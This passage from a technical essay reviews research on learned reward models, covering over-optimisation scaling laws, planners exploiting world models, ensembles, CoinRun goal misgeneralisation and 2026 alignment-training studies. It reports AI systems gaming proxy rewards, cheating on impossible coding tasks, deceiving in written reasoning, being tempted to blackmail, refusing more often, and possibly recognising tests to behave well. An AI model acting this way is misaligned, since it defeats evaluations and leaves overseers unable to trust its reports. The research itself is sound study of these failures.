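One way to estimate preferences is to treat each pair separately. If 60 of 100 people prefer the bus to the flight, the estimate for that pair is 60%. The alternative is to estimate a score for each option from all the comparisons that include it. Suppose 70% also prefer the bus to a hire car and 80% prefer it to a train. The bus's margins over an even split are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Their sum divided by the number of options is 0.6 / 4, which gives the bus a score of 0.15. With 100 people per pair, this score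 uses 300 choices instead of 100, so random errors tend to cancel out.

Formenti and colleagues derive a limit on the largest error in any of the estimated probabilities. With M pairs, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

√[ln(2M/δ) / (2n)]

when each pair is separate, and at most

√[2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / (nK²)]

when the estimates share scores. The next table gives the limits for 100 people per pair and 95% confidence.

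| Number of answers | Number of pairs | Limit with separate pairs | Limit with one score per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Pooling makes little difference with four answers, but with 100, treating each pair separately would take about 37 times as many labels to get the same guarantee. The ratio between the two limits grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, K.

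The example exaggerates the advantage over a real generative judge. A neural network that compares two answers doesn't learn each pair from scratch, because it can use the same features for many pairs. The formulas also give only upper limits on the errors, which may be smaller in practice. Still, any learner needs less data if it assumes a structure that the preferences really have, and this helps because preference data tend to be scarce.

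#### Preferences that go in circles

A scalar reward model gives each answer one score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. A group can have these even when each member's own ranking is consistent. Suppose the three members of the stranded family rank their options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Bus | Flight | Train |
| Father | Flight | Train | Bus |
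| Daughter | Train | Bus | Flight |

Two of the three prefer the bus to the flight, two prefer the flight to the train, and two prefer the train to the bus. A scalar model fits these votes best by giving all three options the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair. More votes from families like this one would not help. A pairwise judge could learn all three majorities, but an assistant would still need some other rule to choose an option, since each one loses to another.

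If preference cycles are rare, a single score is a good choice because it needs much less data and misrepresents few preferences. If they are common, a scalar model's performance will level off below what a pairwise judge could reach, and this could be mistaken for a limit on how well networks learn values when it actually comes from the form of the output.

### What "same architecture" can predict

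A shared architecture partly predicts what a reward model can learn, but not which features it will rely on to score unfamiliar answers. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, explicit and implicit models both fitted nearly all their training pairs, and both could use features that the base model had acquired in pretraining. Yet the same six language models, with the same data and loss, reached 98.8% or 51.5% on one mathematics test, depending on how they produced the reward score. So even if deep networks learn both an agent's utility function and its other abilities, the two could differ by almost any amount in how well they generalise.

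This weakens Millidge's inference but does not support the opposite conclusion. In tests on chat, mathematics and code, the gap between explicit and implicit models was largest in mathematics, where the right answer does not depend on anyone's values. Dependence on wording is a weakness of one way of learning from comparisons, whatever the comparisons are about.

Sensitivity to wording could still affect values more than skills in practice. A policy trained with DPO is itself an implicit reward model, so it learns its preferences in the form most sensitive to wording, and from a fairly small set of comparisons. It learns most of its skills from trillions of tokens of pretraining text, which express the same ideas in many ways. Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on particular words may be one reason DPO often does worse than training a policy against an explicit reward model. If so,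 some of the gap between a policy's values and its skills would come from the training method, and developers could reduce that part without changing the network.

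## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

Choosing among answers by a reward model's score, or training a policy on that score, amounts to searching for high-scoring answers, however the model computes the score. The search finds answers that the reward model would otherwise rarely score, including the ones it overrates most.

### Why the top answer is usually overrated

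The effect is easiest to see in best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. Suppose the true quality of an assistant's itineraries follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. An itinerary can come top because it is good or because its error is favourable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that the expected true quality of an itinerary with score s is

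s · V / (V + W),

where V is the variance of true quality and W is the variance of the error. Here both are 1, so on average half of the winning score is error.

Errors like these reduce the benefit of more answers, but quality still rises with N. Quality falls only if the reward model makes a different kind of error. Suppose one itinerary in 1,000 contains an impossible connection, and the reward model always gives such itineraries the top score although their true quality is −3. The last column of the table shows the results with this error added.

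| Number of answers | Quality of the best answer | Top score | Quality of the chosen answer | Quality of the chosen answer with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

With 10 answers, the flaw appears only 1% of the time and has little effect. With 1,000 answers, it appears 63% of the time, and the chosen itinerary is worse on average than one picked at random. A test on ordinary pairs would almost never include the flaw.

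### The first scaling laws for over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall carefully. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the gold reward instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

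They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The average gold reward closely followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

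The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold reward is α²/4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is 1.25 and takes about 1,400 answers to reach. Halving β doubles the peak to 2.5, but reaching it takes about 200 billion answers. A developer with a fairly robust reward model may therefore never see best-of-N fail. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, because each training step starts from the policy the last one produced.

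Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and α and β changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit came from a smaller β. More comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, while training once on 8,000 different ones helped substantially. This suggests that the proxies lacked preference data rather than training.

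Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one was better at exploiting a fixed reward model. It started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. If more capable policies did exploit reward models better, that would be a serious problem for learned utility functions, and this comparison is weak evidence against it because it covered only two sizes, both far weaker than current policies. Gao and colleagues also warned that their scaling laws might not hold once policies could manipulate a reward model deliberately.

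The gold model is also a poor substitute for people in some cases. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 1,000 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. These experiments measure how well one network learns another's judgements, but not how well those judgements match what people want.

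### How much improvement the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their theory starts with a large pool of possible answers. The reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy takes no account of rewards. The optimised policy can use the M comparisons to choose a suitable answer, but its KL divergence from the starting policy can be at most K. Its gain, Δ, is the expected reward of its choice minus the average reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that

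Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

#### The two halves of the proof

One half limits the gain from a given KL budget, however good the data are. It relies on a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen answer, μ is the average reward and t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so for a normal distribution its average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality then gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

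Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), so Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The other half limits the gain from a given number of comparisons, however large the KL budget. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Since rewards are independent, the data contain no information about any other answer, and choosing one of those yields no expected gain. The policy therefore can't do better than to pick the best suitable answer among those compared, or an average one if none of them is better than average. Call the gain from this ideal choice Z. The quantity e^(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R − μ)) over the suitable compared answers. There are at most 2pM of these on average, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most

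(1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2).

The exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so taking logarithms shows that t times the average of Z is at most ln(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This is the inequality from the first half with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply, so Δ is at most the smaller of the two.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this bound. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers takes M comparisons and gives their full order, so the policy can choose the highest-ranked suitable answer. Because the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the gain falls short of the bound by a factor of only about √2 when M is large. The same rate holds for noisy labels, although the gain may be smaller. A developer should therefore increase the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

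#### A worked example

The next table gives the bound when σ is 1 and the KL budget is too large to matter.

| Comparisons | Every answer suits every prompt (p = 1) | One answer in 1,000 suits a prompt (p = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the bound by only 38% when p is 1, but by about 160% when p is 0.001. The increase is larger in the second case because a thousand comparisons include only about two suitable answers. How quickly the bound grows therefore depends on how much of the data is relevant to a new prompt.

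Measuring gains in standard deviations also makes progress look slow. If quality is normally distributed, about one answer in 21,000 is at least 3.9 standard deviations above average, and about one in 28 million is at least 5.4, so a 38% larger gain requires an answer more than a thousand times rarer. With best-of-N, the KL budget would stop being the limit at about 5,400 answers for a thousand comparisons, and at about 5.4 million answers for a million comparisons.

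#### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with their 70-billion-parameter gold model and three much smaller proxies. The training data came from 1,000 prompts that users had submitted to Chatbot Arena, roughly a third of them about coding. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, and the researchers increased the total from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They used the proxies to choose among as many as 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any number of answers, N.

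With noise-free labels, the curve a + b√(log M), fitted to the results for ten dataset sizes, explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R² of 0.97 to 0.99) for all three proxies. A second optimisation method, which gives higher-scoring answers more weight instead of keeping only the best, produced nearly the same fits. Noise that changed 33.6% of the labels lowered R² to between 0.947 and 0.963 for the two smaller proxies.

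The data rule out growth much faster than √(log M). For the smallest proxy with best-of-N and noise-free labels, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.80 for √M and 0.57 for M. However, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), with an R² of 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to distinguish because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and is close to a straight line when plotted against log M. For the larger proxies with noise-free labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage. Aouad and colleagues did not test a small power of M, such as M^0.05, which would also be hard to distinguish from √(log M) over this range.

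### Does slow growth mean preferences are hard to learn?

The good fit is surprising because the theory leaves out most of what a reward model does. In the theory, comparing a night bus with a flight reveals nothing about a different night bus, but a trained network can use what it learns about one to judge the other. The experiment depended on this ability, since the test prompts were new and almost none of the answers had appeared in the proxies' training data. Taken literally, the theory would predict almost no gain on those prompts.

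Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If so, each "answer" in the theory might stand for a kind of answer, and learning about more kinds would follow the same slow curve. This is plausible, but they don't derive it from the theory, and both constants in a + b√(log M) are free, so the fit supports the shape of the curve more than the explanation for it. The gold rewards also weren't normally distributed, at least for the four prompts the researchers examined. Finally, every increase in comparisons also added prompts, so the experiment can't separate the value of more labels from that of wider coverage.

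Even with a perfect reward, the gain would grow slowly, because part of the slowness comes from selection itself, whatever the system is selecting for. The first half of the proof doesn't use preference data, and it limits the gain to σ√(2K) even for a judge that makes no mistakes. In the table of itineraries, the best answer improves by 0.97 when the number of answers rises from 10 to 100, but by only 0.73 when it rises from 100 to 1,000. A developer who timed N correct programs and picked the fastest would see the same pattern if the programs' speeds were normally distributed.

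To measure how much of the slow growth is specific to preference learning, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a skill, such as judging which of two programs runs faster. If gains in that skill also followed √(log M), slow growth with more comparisons would not be evidence that utility functions scale worse than capabilities. Nobody has published this comparison for the new law.

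### Planners that exploit a learned world model

Some capabilities face a similar problem. A world model is a network that predicts the results of an agent's actions, and a planner searches those predictions for actions that lead to the goal. The search tends to select plans whose results the world model predicts too optimistically, just as best-of-N tends to select answers that the reward model scores too highly. The plan can therefore fail even when the goal is perfectly specified.

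Researchers have known about this for years. In *World Models* (2018), an agent trained inside a learned simulation of a game found a way of moving that made fireballs disappear, which worked only in the simulation. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) describes a planner that was supposed to swing a ball into a cup but tried to pass it through the bottom of the cup instead.

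Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens in recent world models. In one task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in another room. A standard planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, generates similar ones and repeats. After 11 rounds, its plans solved 56% of the problems. After 30 rounds they solved 39%, and after 60 only 28%, although the predicted results kept improving. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall for reward models.

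Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on no more than 8%. Over-optimisation is therefore common in this kind of capability, but its severity varies widely.

In the door task, most of the damage came from wrong labels. In the training images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The world model learned from both and underestimated by half how far an action would move the agent. Its average error on held-out data looked normal, but fine-tuning it on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. Annotators' shared habits could affect a reward model similarly, but there is no simulator to correct them.

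*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same problem with learned world models as with learned rewards. The paper calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real world. If an agent can vary its policy freely, even within a small range, every world model that doesn't rank all policies correctly is exploitable, except trivial ones that rank them all equal. The same theorem applies to reward functions. When an agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, capabilities are worse off than learned utility functions in this respect, because an imperfect but unexploitable reward function nearly always exists, while there is no such guarantee for world models.

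The theorem shows only that a mistaken ranking exists, and the mistake may be tiny. Its possible size grows with how far ahead the agent plans. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the world model can't be wrong by more than ε in both directions about a pair of policies as long as

H < √(ε/δ),

where H is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead and δ is the largest error in the predicted probabilities for one step. With a δ of 0.001 and a horizon of 10 steps, this limits the mistake to about 0.1 out of a possible total of 10, or 1%. With a horizon of 100 steps, the limit is about 10 out of 100, or 10%.

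A shortfall under optimisation is therefore weak evidence that utility functions are unusually fragile. They differ more clearly from capabilities in what happens after a failure. In a version of the door task that stopped each search after 10 rounds, the planner's first plan solved 54% of the problems. Letting the agent see where it had ended up and plan again raised this to 88%. An assistant that books an itinerary its reward model overrates gets no such feedback unless the family complains and the developer uses the complaint. This fits the argument that errors of skill are more readily corrected by experience than errors of value.

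### Ways to contain the problem

People who are more optimistic about learned rewards reply that developers can limit how far they optimise. The simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalising KL divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, and did not produce a better policy at any given KL distance. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a more refined method, HedgeTune, which adjusts how strongly the system selects for the proxy reward, and reports that it did significantly better than ordinary best-of-N. Such limits prevent a decline but don't correct the reward model's errors. For the door task, stopping at the best round gave 56% success, compared with 82% from correcting the labels.

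New labels can address the errors themselves. If a developer trains a new reward model after each of k equal stages of reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gold reward of βd ln k, or about 1.4βd for four stages. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, which they did not test. Retraining also requires a steady supply of new human judgements.

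#### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to lower the score of any answer the reward model is unlikely to judge accurately. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary best-of-N suffers from over-optimisation when N is large, and that a more pessimistic selection method does not get worse as N grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) finds such methods too conservative in practice because they restrict all unusual answers equally, and develops an alternative called caution.

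Caution trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably atypical, so the system subtracts a penalty from the answer's score. Yu and colleagues trained the network on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. Each cell shows accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

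| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty nearly eliminated the decline on familiar problems and raised the peak. It helped less on unfamiliar ones, where the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer. The penalty therefore limited the damage partly by reducing the influence of the learned reward where it was least reliable. Falling back on typical answers is reasonable if they are acceptable, but it can't identify an answer that is both unusual and good. These tests also measured whether answers were correct, so they don't show how well the penalty works for matters of taste.

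Millidge had similarly proposed that reward models should estimate their own uncertainty. The results support his broad point that such estimates can prevent a collapse, but they don't show that the learned reward itself keeps working in unfamiliar situations.

Tian and colleagues tried a different kind of penalty on planners. A second network takes the states predicted by the world model and infers which actions would have led from one state to the next. A plan gets a worse score if these don't match its planned actions. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76% without correcting any labels. The penalty works because actions and their results have to be consistent. It is hard to think of a similar check for preferences, such as whether a family would rather take the bus.

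#### Ensembles and shared errors

An ensemble combines several reward models, in the hope that an answer that exploits one will not exploit the others. The system can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that a reward model should instead output a probability distribution over rewards, and that a single principle would then determine how cautious the score should be.

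All these methods depend on the models making different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly the benefit runs out when they don't. If J reward models have errors of the same size and the average correlation between them is ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth just under two. Under fairly general conditions, the amount by which the ensemble overrates the answer it selects from N candidates grows no faster than √(log N), but adding more models won't remove the part of the error they share.

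Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal that part either. Suppose every model in the ensemble adds a point for a confident tone. They would give the same scores if confident answers really were a point better, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it, and worked better when their members already differed before fine-tuning. In another experiment they describe, an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

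Ensembles have the same weakness when the target is a skill. On the door task, penalising disagreement among five world models raised success only from 39% to 61%, presumably because all five had learned from the same wrong positions. Detecting a shared error takes evidence from outside the ensemble. A program can often supply that evidence for a mathematics problem, but for a family's choice between a night bus and a morning flight it has to come from people, and their judgements may not expose the error if these people share the habits of the original annotators.

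## Whether trained goals and values carry over to new situations

Retraining, penalties and ensembles are ways of coping with errors in a learned reward, but an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward has no errors. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and agents with different goals may behave identically until the situation changes. Testing a reward model on unfamiliar data can't detect this problem, because it only checks the model's scores. Researchers have to put the trained agent in a new situation and watch what it does.

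### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game in the style of Sonic. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents' skills carry over to new levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an experimenter can train an agent on thousands of them and test it on others.

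Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to test goals instead. They trained agents on the usual levels, then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran skilfully to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one the reward specified. Dying or getting stuck would have been a failure of capability.

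An agent that runs to the end will often touch the coin by accident, so its success rate can hide the failure. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done 3.6 percentage points better only because it was better at avoiding obstacles and not getting stuck.

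To define the difference between the two failures exactly, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, τ. The probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, is p_agt(τ). The probability if it is following some rule without a goal, averaged over possible rules, is p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and, on average,

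p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

In a small grid world, one method calculated the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal. The probability was above 99.9% when an agent headed straight for the place where the goal used to be, and 6.7% when an agent got stuck because its starting point had changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers have to judge from behaviour.

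### Why skill and goal came apart

The layout and obstacles varied across the training levels, but the coin's position never did. The agent therefore had to learn to jump and dodge in general to earn the reward, without having to learn anything about coins, because moving right always earned the same reward. Moving right may also be easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to tend to learn substitute goals over the intended one when the substitutes depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

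A travel assistant could acquire a substitute goal in the same way. If the traveller was happy with the fastest route on every training trip, the assistant might learn to minimise travel time. It would then efficiently book the morning flight for the stranded family, even if they would rather take the bus to be sure of seeing the vows.

The agent's training therefore covered the skill much more thoroughly than the goal. The test was also uneven, because moving the coin doesn't change how to jump over an obstacle. Training an agent with coins in many places but only one kind of obstacle, then testing it on new obstacles, could reverse the result. That agent might head for the coin and die on the way. CoinRun shows that skills can carry over when a goal doesn't, but not that goals generally carry over worse. Langosco and colleagues also measured how often agents died or got stuck on levels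 like those used in training, so they give no separate measure of skill on the levels with moved coins.

Experiments that changed the training levels support this explanation. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin much less often in the test, and increasing that share reduced misses further. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Clymer and colleagues saw something similar with reward models, where a handful of examples could change which feature a model relied on.

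A little variety isn't always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go to the corner. They kept going there when the cheese appeared at random within a small region around the corner, even though this no longer always worked. The region had to become quite large before the agents stopped relying on location.

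In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. It had come to pursue keys for their own sake, although they were only a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, as Soares did.

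Sometimes training doesn't determine which goal is correct. One agent learned to go to a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Both choices fit everything it had experienced, so only the developers could say which was a mistake.

#### The judge inside the agent

These agents learn using an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate is a value in the technical sense, so it allows a small test of Millidge's claim that judging generalises better than acting.

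The critic did no better than the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

The actor and the critic had also learned different goals in place of the coin, although both were trained with the same reward on the same levels. In one test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. This is further evidence that shared training does not guarantee equal generalisation. The agent's behaviour was also consistent throughout, whereas Millidge had expected that a utility function that failed to generalise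 would make an agent's actions incoherent.

### Training on documents about AI

Language models might avoid this problem because they learn about honesty and harm before anyone trains their behaviour. Two OpenAI studies from 2026 tested whether training can make such values carry over to new situations, and got opposite results.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026) starts from the worry that models learn to misbehave from stories and discussions about dangerous AI. If they do, documents about well-behaved AI might help. Korbak and colleagues tested this with midtraining, an extra stage of training on documents between pretraining and the later stages. They made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini.

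Korbak and colleagues trained one version of the model on 230,000 synthetic documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI system chooses a good action over a bad one. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, and they explain the choice. A second version trained on the same number of documents in which the AI system chooses the bad action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but not the usual safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the documents.

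The documents made a clear difference on multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in them. The version trained on good examples gave the most aligned answers, and the version trained on bad examples gave the least aligned ones. The difference was smaller on questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety. These questions were slightly less similar to the training documents.

Good and bad examples led to similar scores on five of seven tests of behaviour in chats. The other two were a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail someone, where good examples led to better behaviour, and a test of concern for human well-being, where bad examples did. Korbak and colleagues also tested the models as agents, for instance by giving them coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three versions' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly.

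Training on either kind of document led to chat scores at least as good as training on neither. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the documents made the topic of alignment more prominent, whichever choice the AI system made in them. If they had compared only good examples with no examples, they might have credited the good examples with this improvement.

The three versions did about equally well on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, so differences in capability don't explain the results. These tests don't show whether a skill would have carried over any better. To find out, an experimenter could train a model on documents about AI systems finding bugs in code, then test whether it finds more bugs when working as an agent. Training on such documents might not improve debugging much either. Korbak and colleagues add that 340 million tokens may have been too few.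 That is about a hundred-thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain its larger model.

### Rewarding good behaviour directly

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues instead rewarded a model's own responses. They used a language model to generate realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve subject areas. Each conversation comes with criteria for a good response. In one, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before an important visit in 50 minutes. This would require updating the robots' firmware while most of them are working. The criteria favour a safer workaround, or updating a few robots that are charging, with a clear plan for stopping if something goes wrong.

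These conversations made up 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the model trained on this mix scored 0.607 and the baseline scored 0.406.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 other tests covering deception, cheating, safety, health and mental health. The trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them (83%), and its average gain was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

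In a more demanding experiment, they limited the 5% to conversations about health. This model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, with an average gain of 11.3 points. The table shows four of these tests, on which higher scores are better.

| Test | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
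| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Answering questions about its own goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Avoiding harmful or misaligned answers in general | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

Another model trained on all subject areas except health and science, and it still improved on tests of health and mental health. The benefits therefore did not depend on training and testing on the same subjects.

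#### Checks on other explanations

The gains came from what the researchers rewarded rather than from simply exposing the model to the difficult situations in the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by using the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and following instructions. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, whereas it improved significantly on seven when they rewarded the beneficial traits.

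A model can also score well on safety tests by refusing to answer. The trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In ordinary chats, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on the cases both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave well on them, which is harder to rule out. Sixteen of the 53 tests use data from real ChatGPT users, which should look less like tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 on the other 37. This difference doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it recognised a test, since the tests measure different things and leave different amounts of room for improvement. But it suggests that the overall average overstates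 the benefit for ordinary users.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to push the models towards bad behaviour. With a prompt to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. In another experiment, they fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. A model with the beneficial training lost 0.08 on the general misalignment test, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. This comparison did not include a model with standard reinforcement learning, which might provide the same protection.

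#### What happened to capabilities

The training did not make the model less capable. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on realistic software engineering tasks. Smaller improvements in competition mathematics and following instructions were within the margin of error.

These gains are surprising, since the conversations replaced some of the standard training data. They also make the alignment results harder to interpret. Some of the 53 tests reward accuracy, and a model may give more accurate medical advice because it has become better at science and programming. More importantly, the experiment measured how training in good behaviour affected skills, but not how far training in one skill would carry over to others. If a small amount of training in medicine raised a model's scores in chemistry, coding and law by 11 points, the health-only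 result would look ordinary, but if it improved nothing outside medicine, values would seem to generalise better than skills.

The same study provides some indirect evidence on Soares's view that good thinking has a common structure that good aims lack. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. If alignment were a single trait, a model that did well on one test should usually do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is low but above the range expected by chance (−0.019 to 0.029). One underlying factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% by chance. Good behaviour therefore seems to have some common structure, but not much. Testing Soares's view would also require the same figures for capability tests, which Jagadeesh and colleagues don't give.

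### Why the two results might differ

One likely reason is that the documents described other AI systems, while the rewards acted on the model's own behaviour. A model can learn from a story that an AI system told the truth without becoming more truthful itself. The experiment with helpfulness rewards fits this explanation, since exposure to the conversations had little effect unless the model was also rewarded for the traits.

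The order of training could matter just as much. Korbak and colleagues' models went through a long stage of reinforcement learning after training on the documents, and on most of the chat tests this stage changed their behaviour more than the choice of documents did. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour during reinforcement learning and tested the model when that stage ended. A fairer comparison would then add an equally long stage of training in mathematics and coding, to see whether the gains last.

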